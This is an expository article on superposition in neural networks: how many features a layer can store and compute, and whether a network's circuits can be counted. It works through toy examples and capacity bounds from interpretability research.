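# How many features and circuits a large neural network can hold in superposition, and whether they can all be listed

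## Features, circuits and superposition

Superposition is when a layer of a neural network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in a picture or the language of a sentence. Features can share neurons because only a few features are active on any one input. If each neuron represented one feature, listing the neurons would also list the features. Under superposition, the features have to be found some other way, and nobody knows how many there are.

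How many features, and how many circuits that compute with them, can a network with a given number of neurons and parameters hold? Could anyone list all the circuits of a real network, check each one, and conclude from the result what the network will not do?

### Neurons, features and circuits

A neuron in such a network multiplies each of its inputs by a number (a weight), adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the neuron's activation. In most work on superposition, the function is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5 computes a sum of 2.5 on the inputs 3 and 4, so its activation is 2.5. On the inputs 1 and 4, the sum is −1.5 and the activation is 0.

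Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs. The number of neurons in a layer is its width, D. Training sets the weights and biases, which are the network's N parameters; the neuron above has three. Two neighboring layers of width D have D² weights between them, so two layers of 10,000 neurons have a hundred million. Activations change with every input, while parameters stay fixed once training ends. Because features are patterns in the activations and circuits are patterns in the parameters, the number of each has different limits.

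The curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier, are a simple example of features. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of neurons in an early layer that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron to its own orientation. When the researchers rotated a picture, one neuron gradually stopped firing and its neighbor in the family started firing. Here each neuron carries one feature. More generally, a feature is a direction, meaning a fixed set of proportions across the neurons of a layer (for example, two parts of neuron 5 to one part of neuron 9), and the feature's value is how far the layer's activations extend along it.

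In the same classifier, a neuron in a later layer detects cars. It responds when features from earlier layers indicate windows at the top of its patch of the picture and wheels at the bottom. The window, wheel and car features, and the weights that connect them, form a simple circuit.

### Where the hypothesis came from

In the next layer, Olah and colleagues expected to find another car neuron but found the car feature spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Elsewhere in the network, a single neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

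The 2020 essay called this spreading "superposition" and suggested that it saves the network a neuron, while a later layer can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together. A footnote added the geometric fact behind most later theory, that a space of D dimensions can hold only D exactly perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones.

The idea of superposition had forerunners. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) traces it to work by Arora and colleagues on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a language model. They suggested that the embedding of a word with several senses is a sum of vectors, one per sense. Cheung and colleagues had asked a related question, whether one set of weights can hold several independent models. Mathematicians had long studied compressed sensing, which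 recovers a long list of mostly zeros from a few measurements, and neuroscientists had their own theories of how populations of neurons share a code.

The 2022 paper added a demonstration of superposition in small networks whose true features were known because the researchers had made them up. They trained the networks to compress these synthetic features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. When a network had two dimensions for five features that were always active, it kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When the five features were equally important and each was active 5 percent of the time, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. From such results, the researchers conjectured that real networks noisily imitate much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron. They expected superposition to occur in real networks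 too, but were much less sure that the pentagons would.

A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition, because superposition requires feature directions that overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample in which two features, each on its own neuron, are rotated together by 45 degrees. Both neurons then respond to both features, but the two directions are still perpendicular, so neither feature interferes with the other.

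### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case of superposition stores two features in a single number. Let f₁ and f₂ each be present (1) with a small probability p, independently of each other, and absent (0) otherwise. The layer stores f₁ as +1 and f₂ as −1, so it holds only h = f₁ − f₂. f₁ is then read back as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h).

| f₁ | f₂ | Stored h | Read back as f₁ | Read back as f₂ | Probability |
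|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (1 − p)² |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | p(1 − p) |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | p(1 − p) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | p² |

The readout fails only in the last row, where both features are present and cancel, so it marks both as absent. No other readout could do better on that row, because h = 0 also when neither feature is present. This failure has probability p², so if each feature is present on one input in a hundred, the readout fails on one input in ten thousand.

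Shi and colleagues score readouts by R², the share of a feature's variance that the readout explains. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The ReLU readout scores 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 0.99 at p = 0.01 and approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

A linear readout, which can only multiply h by a constant and add another constant, does far worse. Its best possible R² is the squared correlation between f₁ and h. Their covariance and the variance of f₁ are both p(1 − p), and the variance of h is twice that, so the squared correlation is exactly 1/2 for every p, and making the features rarer does not help. The table shows that a good readout of f₁ has to stay flat as h goes from −1 to 0 and then rise as h goes from 0 to 1, which a ReLU can do and a straight line cannot.

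Sharing the dimension occasionally fails, but the alternative is to give the whole dimension to f₁ and always report f₂ as absent. The average squared error is then p, compared with 2p² for sharing, so sharing is more accurate whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.01, the errors are 0.01 and 0.0002. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on a closely related problem, and the networks learned the +1 and −1 arrangement once the features were sparse enough. As sparsity increased, the switch to this arrangement was abrupt.

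Whether a layer holds two features depends on the kind of readout and on how often the features occur together. Every capacity figure depends on conditions like these, and two figures that seem to contradict each other are often based on different conditions.

### Features stored, features computed, circuits held

Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that researchers have used to discuss capacity. Three counts matter when asking how much a network contains, and people often mix them up.

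The number of features stored, M, is the number of values a single layer can hold such that a readout recovers each of them to a stated accuracy when at most k are active. The one-dimensional example stores two features and performs no computation on them, since it outputs the same values it receives.

The number of features computed is how many new features a layer can produce from old ones while they share neurons. Elhage and colleagues tested this with the absolute value. A network can compute |x| exactly as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which takes two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons would handle 20 features. Their networks had 40 neurons and 100 features, and when the features were sparse, the networks learned to approximate the absolute value for more features than they had neurons. Computing features still requires a larger network than storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity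 of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that for a broad class of tasks, computing M features takes at least on the order of √(M log M) neurons, whereas Shi and colleagues note that representing M yes-or-no features can take only on the order of log M dimensions.

T is the number of circuits held in the whole network, since a circuit may run through many layers and compute many intermediate features along the way. The circuits can be pictured as T small networks, each of width d, embedded in one large network of width D, with at most z of them active on any input. Each small network needs its own weights, so the number of parameters limits how many circuits the large network can hold. Doubling the number of layers doubles the parameters, and therefore the room for circuits, without changing how much each layer can store.

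### What counts as one

All three counts require a way to tell where one feature or circuit ends and the next begins. Elhage and colleagues found it hard to define "feature" satisfactorily. They considered three definitions and tentatively used the one in which a feature is a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to representing.

In practice, the number of features found in a model depends on the tool used to find them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, and whoever trains it chooses the length of the list. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) discusses a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as plain characters) that split into three separate features for letters, digits and encoded text when researchers lengthened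 the list. Whether the model has one base64 feature or three therefore depends partly on the length of the list.

Circuits are harder to count than features. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, define a circuit as any part of the network's wiring diagram that contains a path from input to output. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and then tested every such part on its own. Eighty-five of them computed XOR perfectly. The neurons in each of these 85 could also be read as logic gates in multiple ways, 535.8 on average. The network could therefore be said to hold one circuit, 85, or about 45,500, depending on how circuits are counted.

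The surplus of explanations may be partly because the network has more capacity than its simple task needs. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several logic gates at once, although the decline stopped at about four. But language models can also have several circuits for the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that perform a standard exercise, which is to prefer "Mary" as the next word after "Mary and John went to the shop and John gave a drink to". By penalizing overlap, they found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each do the exercise perfectly with everything else switched off. The circuits share 96 connections, 4.1 percent of the distinct connections across both. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters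 also have multiple circuits for the same task.

These two circuits may not be independent mechanisms. When Chen and colleagues removed either one, the rest of GPT-2 scored about 46 percent, no better than a coin toss, although it still contained more than nine tenths of the other circuit. Counting one circuit per identifiable job gives one here, while counting working subnetworks gives at least 20, the number the group later found. Under the formal definition in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), the count has no upper limit, because adding a variable that doesn't affect the output produces a new circuit.

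Theorems about capacity avoid this problem. T is definite because the person proving the theorem lists the T circuits first and then shows that they fit in the network. Nobody has written down such a list for a trained network.

### Three meanings of exhaustive search

"Exhaustive search" can mean enumeration, which is listing all the circuits a network holds to produce a complete catalogue rather than a sample. Elhage and colleagues wanted enumeration for safety, because a list of every feature would let researchers make claims about all of them, including about problems nobody had thought to look for.

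Listing circuits can also mean trying every subset of the network's parts, and n parts have 2ⁿ subsets. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tried all 4,096 subsets of groups of 12 neurons in small language models. Overwriting all 12 could change a model's answer to a Lion King riddle from "Scar" to "Simba", and in one model four of them were enough. The full group changed the preferred answer on 28 questions, and on 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. But Yavuz had drawn most of each group from a shortlist of 300 neurons, which has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ subsets. Even for networks with hidden layers of at most five neurons, Méloux and colleagues had to leave out the denser subnetworks.

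The huge number of possible subsets tells us little about how long a list of a network's features and circuits would be. A library of 300 books also allows 2³⁰⁰ selections, but its catalogue has only 300 entries. It is still an open question whether a network's features and circuits can be listed without going through the subsets.

Finally, the phrase can mean checking each circuit for harm. Given a list, the work grows in proportion to T. *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, a LessWrong essay, is about checking in this sense. It guesses that a trillion-parameter model holds fewer than a quadrillion circuits and suggests that thorough safety training could check and select nearly all of them. Training would strengthen, weaken or delete circuits without anyone listing them, so there would be no record of which ones it had reached.

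It is also unclear what a check should look for. A model that represents the world will have features for deception, just as it has features for dogs, so finding a deception feature is not evidence of a fault. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggested a subtler claim, that no deception feature takes part in specified circuits. Establishing this would require knowing how the features connect, as well as having a list of them.

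## How many features a layer can store

A layer stores features by adding them up. Write the direction of feature i as aᵢ, a list of D numbers scaled to have length 1. The layer's activations are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value xᵢ, so inactive features contribute nothing. The simplest readout of feature i is the dot product of the activations with aᵢ (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products). It gives

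xᵢ + Σ xⱼ (aᵢ · aⱼ), summed over the other active features j.

The first term is the right answer and the rest is interference. The overlap of two directions, aᵢ · aⱼ, is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. The interference vanishes if all the directions are perpendicular, but they can't all be perpendicular once M exceeds D.

### The smallest possible overlap

In 1974 Welch found how small the overlaps can be. Shi and colleagues give a brief derivation, which starts from a square matrix of all M² dot products between directions. Each diagonal entry is a direction's dot product with itself, which is 1, so the diagonal adds up to M. The eigenvalues of a matrix (the factors by which it stretches space along certain axes) have the same sum as its diagonal. At most D of the eigenvalues are nonzero, because the directions lie in a space of D dimensions.

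If D numbers add up to M, the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, and it is then M²/D. For this kind of matrix, the squared eigenvalues have the same sum as the squared entries. Subtracting the M ones on the diagonal leaves at least M(M − D)/D for the M(M − 1) overlaps. The average squared overlap is therefore at least

(M − D) / (D(M − 1)),

and the largest overlap is at least the square root of that.

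The regular pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found in their toy networks represents five features in two dimensions (M = 5, D = 2), so its average squared overlap must be at least 0.375. Neighboring corners overlap by about 0.31 and non-neighboring corners by about −0.81, and the squares of the exact values average 0.375, the minimum possible.

When the number of features M is much larger than the layer's width D, the Welch bound on the largest overlap approaches 1/√D, which is 0.011 for a layer of width 8,192. If a network could tolerate only half that overlap, it could store at most about 10,900 features in the layer, a third more than the layer has neurons. If it can tolerate more than 1/√D, the Welch bound no longer limits M.

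The bound also holds when a feature is read out with a vector other than its own direction. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, prove the same minimum for every linear readout, once each readout vector is scaled to pick up its own feature at full strength. They also found that random directions give an average squared interference at most 0.05 percent above this minimum. A network whose interference is close to the minimum has therefore not necessarily learned an efficient arrangement.

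Feature directions in trained models interfere slightly more than random directions would. Borobia and colleagues measured 40 released matrices, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from inside a model, and found interference between 0.55 and 20 percent above the minimum. For autoencoders from a copy of the model with random weights, the excess was less than 0.7 percent. This suggests that the excess comes from what the model learned, perhaps because related features have related directions.

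### Counting random directions

Random directions are nearly as good as any on average, so they are a natural way to estimate how many fit. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives a short proof. It sets each entry of every direction to +1/√D or −1/√D by a coin flip, so each direction has length 1. The overlap of two directions is then the average of D independent terms that are each +1 or −1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, the chance that the overlap exceeds ε in absolute value is at most 2·exp(−Dε²/2).

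M directions form fewer than M²/2 pairs. The chance that at least one pair is bad is no more than the sum of the chances for each pair (the union bound), so it is less than M²·exp(−Dε²/2). This expression equals 1 when M = exp(Dε²/4). The chance of a bad pair is then below 1, so a set of exp(Dε²/4) directions with every overlap below ε must exist. With a tenth as many directions, the coin flips produce no bad pair at least 99 percent of the time.

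This count is closely related to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984, which shows that M points fit into a number of dimensions proportional to log M with their distances nearly unchanged. For D = 8,192, the formula gives:

| Largest overlap allowed (ε) | Directions that fit, exp(Dε²/4) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 167 |
| 0.10 | 8 × 10⁸ |
| 0.11 | 6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.15 | 1 × 10²⁰ |
| 0.20 | 4 × 10³⁵ |

The number in the first row is smaller than D, although 8,192 perpendicular directions fit, because the formula gives a number that is guaranteed to fit, not the maximum. A theorem that Alon published in 2003 implies an upper bound of a similar form, in which even the best arrangement raises the exponent by at most a factor of order log(1/ε).

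This formula is hard to use for estimates because ε appears squared in the exponent. Doubling ε raises the count to its fourth power, and increasing ε from 0.10 to 0.11 multiplies the count by 74. Determining whether a layer has room for a billion features or a hundred billion would require knowing ε, the network's tolerance for overlap, to two digits, and there is no agreed way to measure it.

Calculating the overlap from the number of features, M, is much more stable than calculating M from the overlap. Among M random directions in D dimensions, a typical direction's largest overlap with any other is a little below √(2 ln M / D). With 16,000 directions in 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2, that overlap is between 0.14 and 0.15. With ten trillion directions in 8,192 dimensions, it is about 0.08. So the wider model could hold hundreds of millions of times as many features as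 the smaller one, and each would still overlap less with its nearest neighbor.

### Reading several features at once

Small overlaps between pairs of directions do not guarantee that the features can be read, because the layer holds a sum of several directions. For example, three directions in a plane are as far apart as possible when they are at 120 degrees to one another. But Shi and colleagues point out that their sum is zero if all three features are active with equal values, as it was for the two opposite features in one dimension.

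In a large layer, interference from many active features can add up. If every overlap is below ε, then k active features can shift a readout by up to kε. With ε = 0.1 and 100 active features, the interference could be ten times as large as the signal. Telling a present feature (1) from an absent one (0) requires an error below one half, so correct readouts are guaranteed for the 8 × 10⁸ directions in the table only when at most five features are active.

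Garg and colleagues ask how wide a layer must be for a linear readout to work on every input where at most k of M features are active. Feature values lie between −1 and 1, each feature has one direction and one fixed readout vector, and every readout must be accurate to within δ. They prove that a width of k² log M times a constant that depends on δ is enough, and that the layer can be at most slightly narrower.

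The first half follows from the random directions. If every overlap is below δ/k, then k active features cause a total error below δ. Substituting ε = δ/k into the count above gives a width of 4k² ln M / δ². For 8 × 10⁸ features with 100 active and δ = 1/2, the width is about 3.3 million neurons.

The second half of the argument has to rule out better arrangements, including ones where readout vectors differ from feature directions. The dot products between readout vectors and feature directions form an M × M matrix. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, or the readouts would fail on single features. Its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, is at most D. Alon's theorem shows that if the rank of such a matrix is too low, at least one off-diagonal entry must be large.

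One large entry is not enough to break the readout, so Garg and colleagues apply the theorem to every group of M/(4k + 1) features. If D is too small, every such group contains a pair with interference above δ/k. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and lines, then implies that there are so many such pairs that some readout vector picks up more than δ/k from each of 2k other features. At least k of these disturbances have the same sign. An input that activates exactly k of the features causing them produces an error above δ, so the readout fails.

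The lower bound on the width is of order (k²/log k)·log(M/k). It holds when δ is greater than √5·k^(3/2)/√M, which is a mild condition for large M. With a billion features (M) and 100 active (k), δ only has to be above about 0.07.

Adding a bias and a ReLU to the readout does not improve the scaling. Garg and colleagues prove nearly the same lower bound for yes-or-no features that a readout only has to classify correctly, provided k is below √M. A ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so if it separates inputs with the feature from inputs without it, a threshold on the linear readout does too. The ReLU did help in the earlier one-dimensional example, but that example was scored on average accuracy, and the readout could fail when both features were present.

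Feature directions do not have to be nearly perpendicular, as long as each feature's readout vector has little overlap with the other features' directions. Garg and colleagues construct layers where all the feature directions are nearly parallel but the features can still be read out, because the component that the directions share does not affect the readouts. These arrangements need longer vectors, because features must be nearly perpendicular if all directions and readout vectors have length close to 1. Still, a high cosine similarity between two features in a real model does not by itself prove that they interfere.

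### Better readouts and ordinary inputs

A more elaborate readout can work with much less width. Work on compressed sensing has shown since the mid-2000s that a width of order k log(M/k) suffices for exact recovery. The readout finds the list of feature values that would produce the observed activations and has the smallest sum of absolute values. This method, called sparse optimization, works if the encoding roughly preserves the Euclidean length of every sparse list. Two different lists with k active features then cannot produce the same activations, because their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries and the encoding would have to map it to zero. Suitable random directions give the encoding this property with high probability.

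A single layer cannot run such an optimization, which takes many steps, but several layers together might. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) cites a proof that transformers, the architecture of most language models, can implement an iterative method of this kind. If trained models do this, they could pack features more densely than a one-step linear readout could detect.

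The other way to avoid the k² is to give up the guarantee for every input. In the worst case, all k active features disturb the same readout in the same direction. For a typical set of features, some disturbances are positive and some negative, so they largely cancel. Each is around 1/√D in size, where D is the layer's width, and k of them add up to around √(k/D), as in a random walk. With 100 active features and a width of 8,192, the total is about 0.11, compared with a worst case of 10 for directions that overlap by 0.1.

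Vompa turns this into a bound. For random directions and any fixed set of k active features, the dot-product readout is accurate to within δ on all M features, except with probability q, if

D ≥ (2k/δ²)·ln(2M/q).

With M = 8 × 10⁸, δ = 1/2 and a failure probability of 1 percent, a layer of width 8,192 can have 39 features active at once, compared with five under the worst-case guarantee. A small fraction of sets of 39 features will still be misread. In simulations with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions, a refined version of the formula closely predicted the failure rate when failures were uncommon.

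Two other papers find the same scaling under slightly different conditions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves that a ReLU readout with suitable biases can recover random sets of up to order D/log M active features. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies the harder task of detecting whether two given features are both active, and finds that the necessary width is still of order k log M. When k is small enough relative to M, the constant factor ranges from 2 to 16, depending on the choice of bias and on whether the expected number of errors must vanish or only the probability of any error.

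| Readout | Inputs it must handle | Width needed, up to a constant | Value for M = 8 × 10⁸, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map | Every set of k features | k² ln M | 205,000 |
| One linear map | Nearly all sets of k features | k ln M | 2,050 |
| Sparse optimization | Every set of k features | k ln(M/k) | 1,590 |

The constants matter in practice. For nearly all sets, Vompa's formula gives about 20,600 neurons rather than 2,050. But in all three rows M appears only inside a logarithm, while k multiplies it, so the number of neurons needed depends much more on how many features are active at once (k) than on how many exist (M).

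### An estimate from real embeddings

In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) tries to measure ε in real models instead of assuming it. A language model has an embedding for each token (a word or piece of a word), with the same width as the model's later layers. Guha computes the cosine similarity of every pair of embeddings and takes the mean plus two standard deviations as the allowed overlap. The paper treats similarities below this threshold as accidental and those above it as reflecting a real relation, such as that between "cat" and "cats".

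For Llama 2 7B, with a width of 4,096, this gives ε = 0.0645. The formula for random directions then allows only 277 of them, even after Guha fits its constant to simulations. The model has 32,000 tokens, and Guha concludes that training packs directions much more tightly than chance. To model the tighter packing, Guha used gradient descent to push up to 32,000 vectors as far apart as possible in spaces of up to 4,096 dimensions and fitted a new formula to the results. Some of the estimates for dozens of open models are:

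| Model | Width | Estimated ε | Estimated number of directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 2 | 2,560 | 0.055 | 5 × 10⁵ |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 0.065 | 4 × 10⁷ |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7,168 | 0.059 | 1 × 10⁹ |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 0.044 | 4 × 10⁷ |
| Llama 2 70B | 8,192 | 0.100 | 8 × 10¹⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 1 × 10¹¹ |

For many other models, including most of the small ones, ε was above 0.2. Guha gives no estimate for these because their embeddings are not close to perpendicular.

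The 32,000 trained embeddings of Llama 2 7B are packed less well than random directions by Guha's measure, which agrees with what Borobia and colleagues found. Guha sets ε at the mean similarity plus two standard deviations. For 32,000 random directions of width 4,096, ε would be about 0.031, less than half the value for Llama 2 7B. Comparing the number of embeddings with the figure of 277 does not show that training beats chance, because that figure is for directions where every pair overlaps by less than ε. Some pairs of embeddings must overlap by more than ε. If the similarities follow a bell curve, about 2 percent of the pairs do, which is more than ten million.

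The estimates also depend heavily on the version of the formula used. Guha fitted two versions of the new formula, and both match the simulated data almost perfectly. But for Llama 2 7B, one gives 40 million directions and the other about 2 billion, because both extrapolate from at most 32,000 vectors. Guha warns that the absolute values are unreliable and recommends using them only to compare models. Even those comparisons seem doubtful, because the estimates for Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B differ by a factor of nearly 200 million, although the two models have the same width.

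Guha also acknowledges that the features in later layers may not be arranged like the embeddings. The estimate is of how many directions can fit if every two are nearly perpendicular, and it does not account for how many features are active at once.

### The limit from numerical precision

None of these bounds depends on how precisely a neuron's activation is stored. With unlimited precision, a single neuron could hold any number of yes-or-no features, one for each binary digit of its activation. Real networks use a fixed number of bits, often 16. A layer of D neurons with b bits each has at most 2^(Db) different states, so no readout can distinguish more inputs than that.

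If the features could be active in any combination, a layer of width D with b bits per dimension could hold at most Db of them, which is 131,072 for a width of 8,192 and 16 bits. The limit is much higher if only a few features are active at once. There are about (eM/k)^k ways to choose k active features out of M, where e is about 2.718, so recording the choice takes about k·log₂(eM/k) bits. For 8 × 10⁸ features with 100 active, that is about 2,400 bits, less than 2 percent of the layer's total. The layer would run out of bits only at about 7,200 active features. Recording how strongly each feature is active would take more bits, but for yes-or-no features, interference becomes a problem long before precision does.

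Models also seem to use only a small part of their precision. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how much text a language model can recover from one input vector. With the model's weights fixed, they adjusted a separate vector for each text until the model reproduced the text from it. Llama 3.1 8B could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens of a book this way, and 792 tokens of random words.

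A model can predict part of an ordinary text without the vector, so Kuratov and colleagues also measured how much the vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text. The reduction was about 2,100 bits for Llama 3.2 1B, or 6 percent of the 32,768 bits in its input vector, and about 4,900 bits for Llama 3.1 8B, or 7 percent of the bits in its larger vector. They found these vectors by search, so the results show how much a model can decode from a vector, not how much it stores in one during normal processing.

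### Stored, readable and used

Storage capacity is an upper limit on the number of features in a layer. Although 40 million directions fit into a layer, training may not have put a feature in each of them.

The bounds also take the feature values as given. In a real network, an earlier layer has to compute them, and the number it can compute grows only roughly with the square of its width. The next layer is also a bottleneck because, as Garg and colleagues note, a layer of D neurons contains only D linear readouts. If a layer holds 8 × 10⁸ features and the next has 8,192 neurons, the next layer cannot read each feature separately, so each of its neurons has to respond to a combination of many features.

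A network may not use a feature even if researchers can read it accurately. Shi and colleagues describe a proof that, in certain networks with random weights, a linear readout can recover the AND of every pair of inputs (whether both are present). Nobody trained those networks to compute ANDs, and nothing in them uses the results. To find out whether a trained network uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature's value and see whether the network's behavior changes.

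## How many new features a layer can compute

The number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, but the number of new features it can compute is limited to roughly the square of its width. Computing is more limited because the layer has to bring particular stored features together, pass them through a ReLU and leave the result where the next layer can use it, whereas storing a feature only requires holding its value until a later layer reads it.

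Most of the theory is about computing the AND of two yes-or-no features, which is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. A single neuron computes it exactly as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), because the sum inside is 1 when both features are present and 0 or −1 otherwise. Other functions of two features can be built from AND by addition. For example, "exactly one of the two" equals x₁ + x₂ − 2(x₁ AND x₂).

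M features form M(M − 1)/2 pairs, so a layer that used one neuron to compute the AND of each pair would need 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features. If few features are active at once, most of those neurons would output 0 on any given input, which suggests that the ANDs could share neurons.

### Sharing neurons at random

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, showed how to share neurons. They connect each neuron to a random selection of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1. A neuron's activation is the number of its connected features that are active, minus one, or 0 if that is negative, so it responds only when at least two of them are active. A linear readout then reads the AND of two features by averaging the activations of all the neurons connected to both.

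Suppose that a layer has 10,000 neurons and each connects to each feature with probability 0.05. A feature then reaches about 500 neurons, and two features A and B share about 25. If four features are active, the average over those 25 neurons is typically as follows:

| Active features | Correct value of A AND B | Typical readout |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and two others | 1 | 1.10 |
| A and three others | 0 | 0.15 |
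| Four others | 0 | 0.01 |

A threshold of one half separates the first row from the other two. The typical readouts depend only on how many features are active and how densely the neurons connect, not on the total number of features. But 25 neurons are a small sample, so among thousands of pairs, a few will have an unlucky set of shared neurons and give the wrong answer. More features therefore require larger shared groups.

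For the general proof, Hänni and colleagues set the connection probability to log² M/√D, which gives each pair about log⁴ M shared neurons. They require every readout to be within ε of the correct value and hold k, the number of active features, fixed. The readout error is then at most of order log⁴ M/√D, so a width of order log⁸ M/ε² is enough to compute all M(M − 1)/2 ANDs.

For very large M, sharing neurons between pairs takes far fewer neurons than giving each pair its own, because log⁸ M grows more slowly than any power of M. At realistic sizes, though, the eighth power is large. Shi and colleagues calculate that log⁸ of a million is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ with logarithms to base 2. One neuron per pair would take 5 × 10¹¹, so sharing reduces the number of neurons by a factor of 20 if the theorem's unstated constant is 1. With ε = 0.1, dividing by ε² multiplies the width by 100, and sharing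 then takes more neurons than using one per pair. With natural logarithms, log⁸ of a million is only 1.3 × 10⁹. The theorem shows how the width grows with M, but it gives no usable estimate for a particular layer.

### Inputs that already overlap

So far each feature has had its own input to the layer. In a real network the input features would be in superposition, so each neuron would have to read its features from overlapping directions. Hänni and colleagues handle this by multiplying together the weights that read the features and the weights that connect the features to neurons. The product is a single weight matrix, so the network never has to represent the M features separately.

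The drawback is more interference. Ignoring logarithms, a neuron connects to about M/√D features and reads each one with a random error of about 1/√D. These errors add up like the steps of a random walk, to about √(M/D^1.5), which is small only if D is well above M^(2/3). Hänni and colleagues give this M^(2/3) in their abstract, but their single-layer theorem has a smaller width of order √M/ε², again ignoring logarithms.

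Errors also accumulate if the outputs of one such layer feed another, so Hänni and colleagues insert an error-correcting layer between every two computing layers. Its basic operation is rounding, which two ReLUs can perform. The function 2·ReLU(x − ¼) − 2·ReLU(x − ¾) turns anything below ¼ into 0 and anything above ¾ into 1. Giving each feature its own two ReLUs would require more neurons than features, so the correcting layer again has the features share neurons, through a random code. It can correct up to about D^1.5 features, provided the incoming interference is no more than about 1/√D.

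A network of width about M^(2/3)·k² that alternates the two kinds of layer can carry out multi-layer circuits with M features per layer, on all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs. Shi and colleagues note that the published argument is a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

If trained networks correct errors in this way, small changes to their activations should hardly change the output. Heimersheim and Mendel found this effect in experiments on the smallest GPT-2, which Hänni and colleagues cite as weak evidence of error correction. According to Borobia and colleagues, more recent perturbation experiments on large language models have found signs of error correction specific to individual features.

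### A limit from counting tasks

Adler and Shavit worked out how far sharing can go by counting the tasks a network might have to perform, without analyzing its neurons. Let M now be the number of ANDs that the network has to compute, and fix the M pairs of features that they combine. The ANDs can be assigned to the M outputs in M! = M × (M − 1) × … × 1 possible orders. Each order is a different task, because it changes which output some pairs should activate. For example, switching on features 3 and 8 might have to activate output 1 in one order and output 2 in another.

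Suppose that one architecture can perform all of these tasks, depending on how someone sets its weights. Different tasks need different settings, and B bits have only 2^B settings, so 2^B must be at least M!. By Stirling's approximation for M!,

B ≥ log₂ M! ≈ M log₂ M − 1.44M.

A layer of width D has D² weights. If each weight has a fixed number of bits, the total number of bits is proportional to D². M log M can therefore be at most of order D², so M can be at most of order D²/log D.

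A layer with a width of 8,192 and 16 bits per weight has about 1.07 billion bits, enough for at most 45 million ANDs. That is about 5,500 per neuron, but far fewer than the 10²⁰ directions that fit into the same layer with overlaps below 0.15. With 4-bit weights, the limit falls to about 12 million ANDs. Adler and Shavit interpret their result as a limit on how far anyone can compress a model without reducing the range of tasks it can perform.

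Adler and Shavit prove the same bound for a network that performs no logic and only copies each of M inputs to a specified output, so the limit has little to do with AND. The network needs its parameters to record which inputs go with which outputs, a record that isn't needed just to store features.

Real networks make mistakes, and a network that may be wrong on some inputs could use the same weights for two similar tasks. Adler and Shavit therefore keep only orders that differ from one another on more than a fraction 2δ of the inputs, where δ is the fraction on which the network may be wrong. The network's behavior is then always closer to the intended order than to any other, just as an error-correcting code lets a receiver identify a garbled message. Enough orders remain that the bound, in bits, still grows as M log M for any fixed δ below one half.

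Most inputs with two active features complete none of the M chosen pairs, so a network that always outputs 0 would be right on them. The proof therefore uses only M inputs, each of which completes a different pair.

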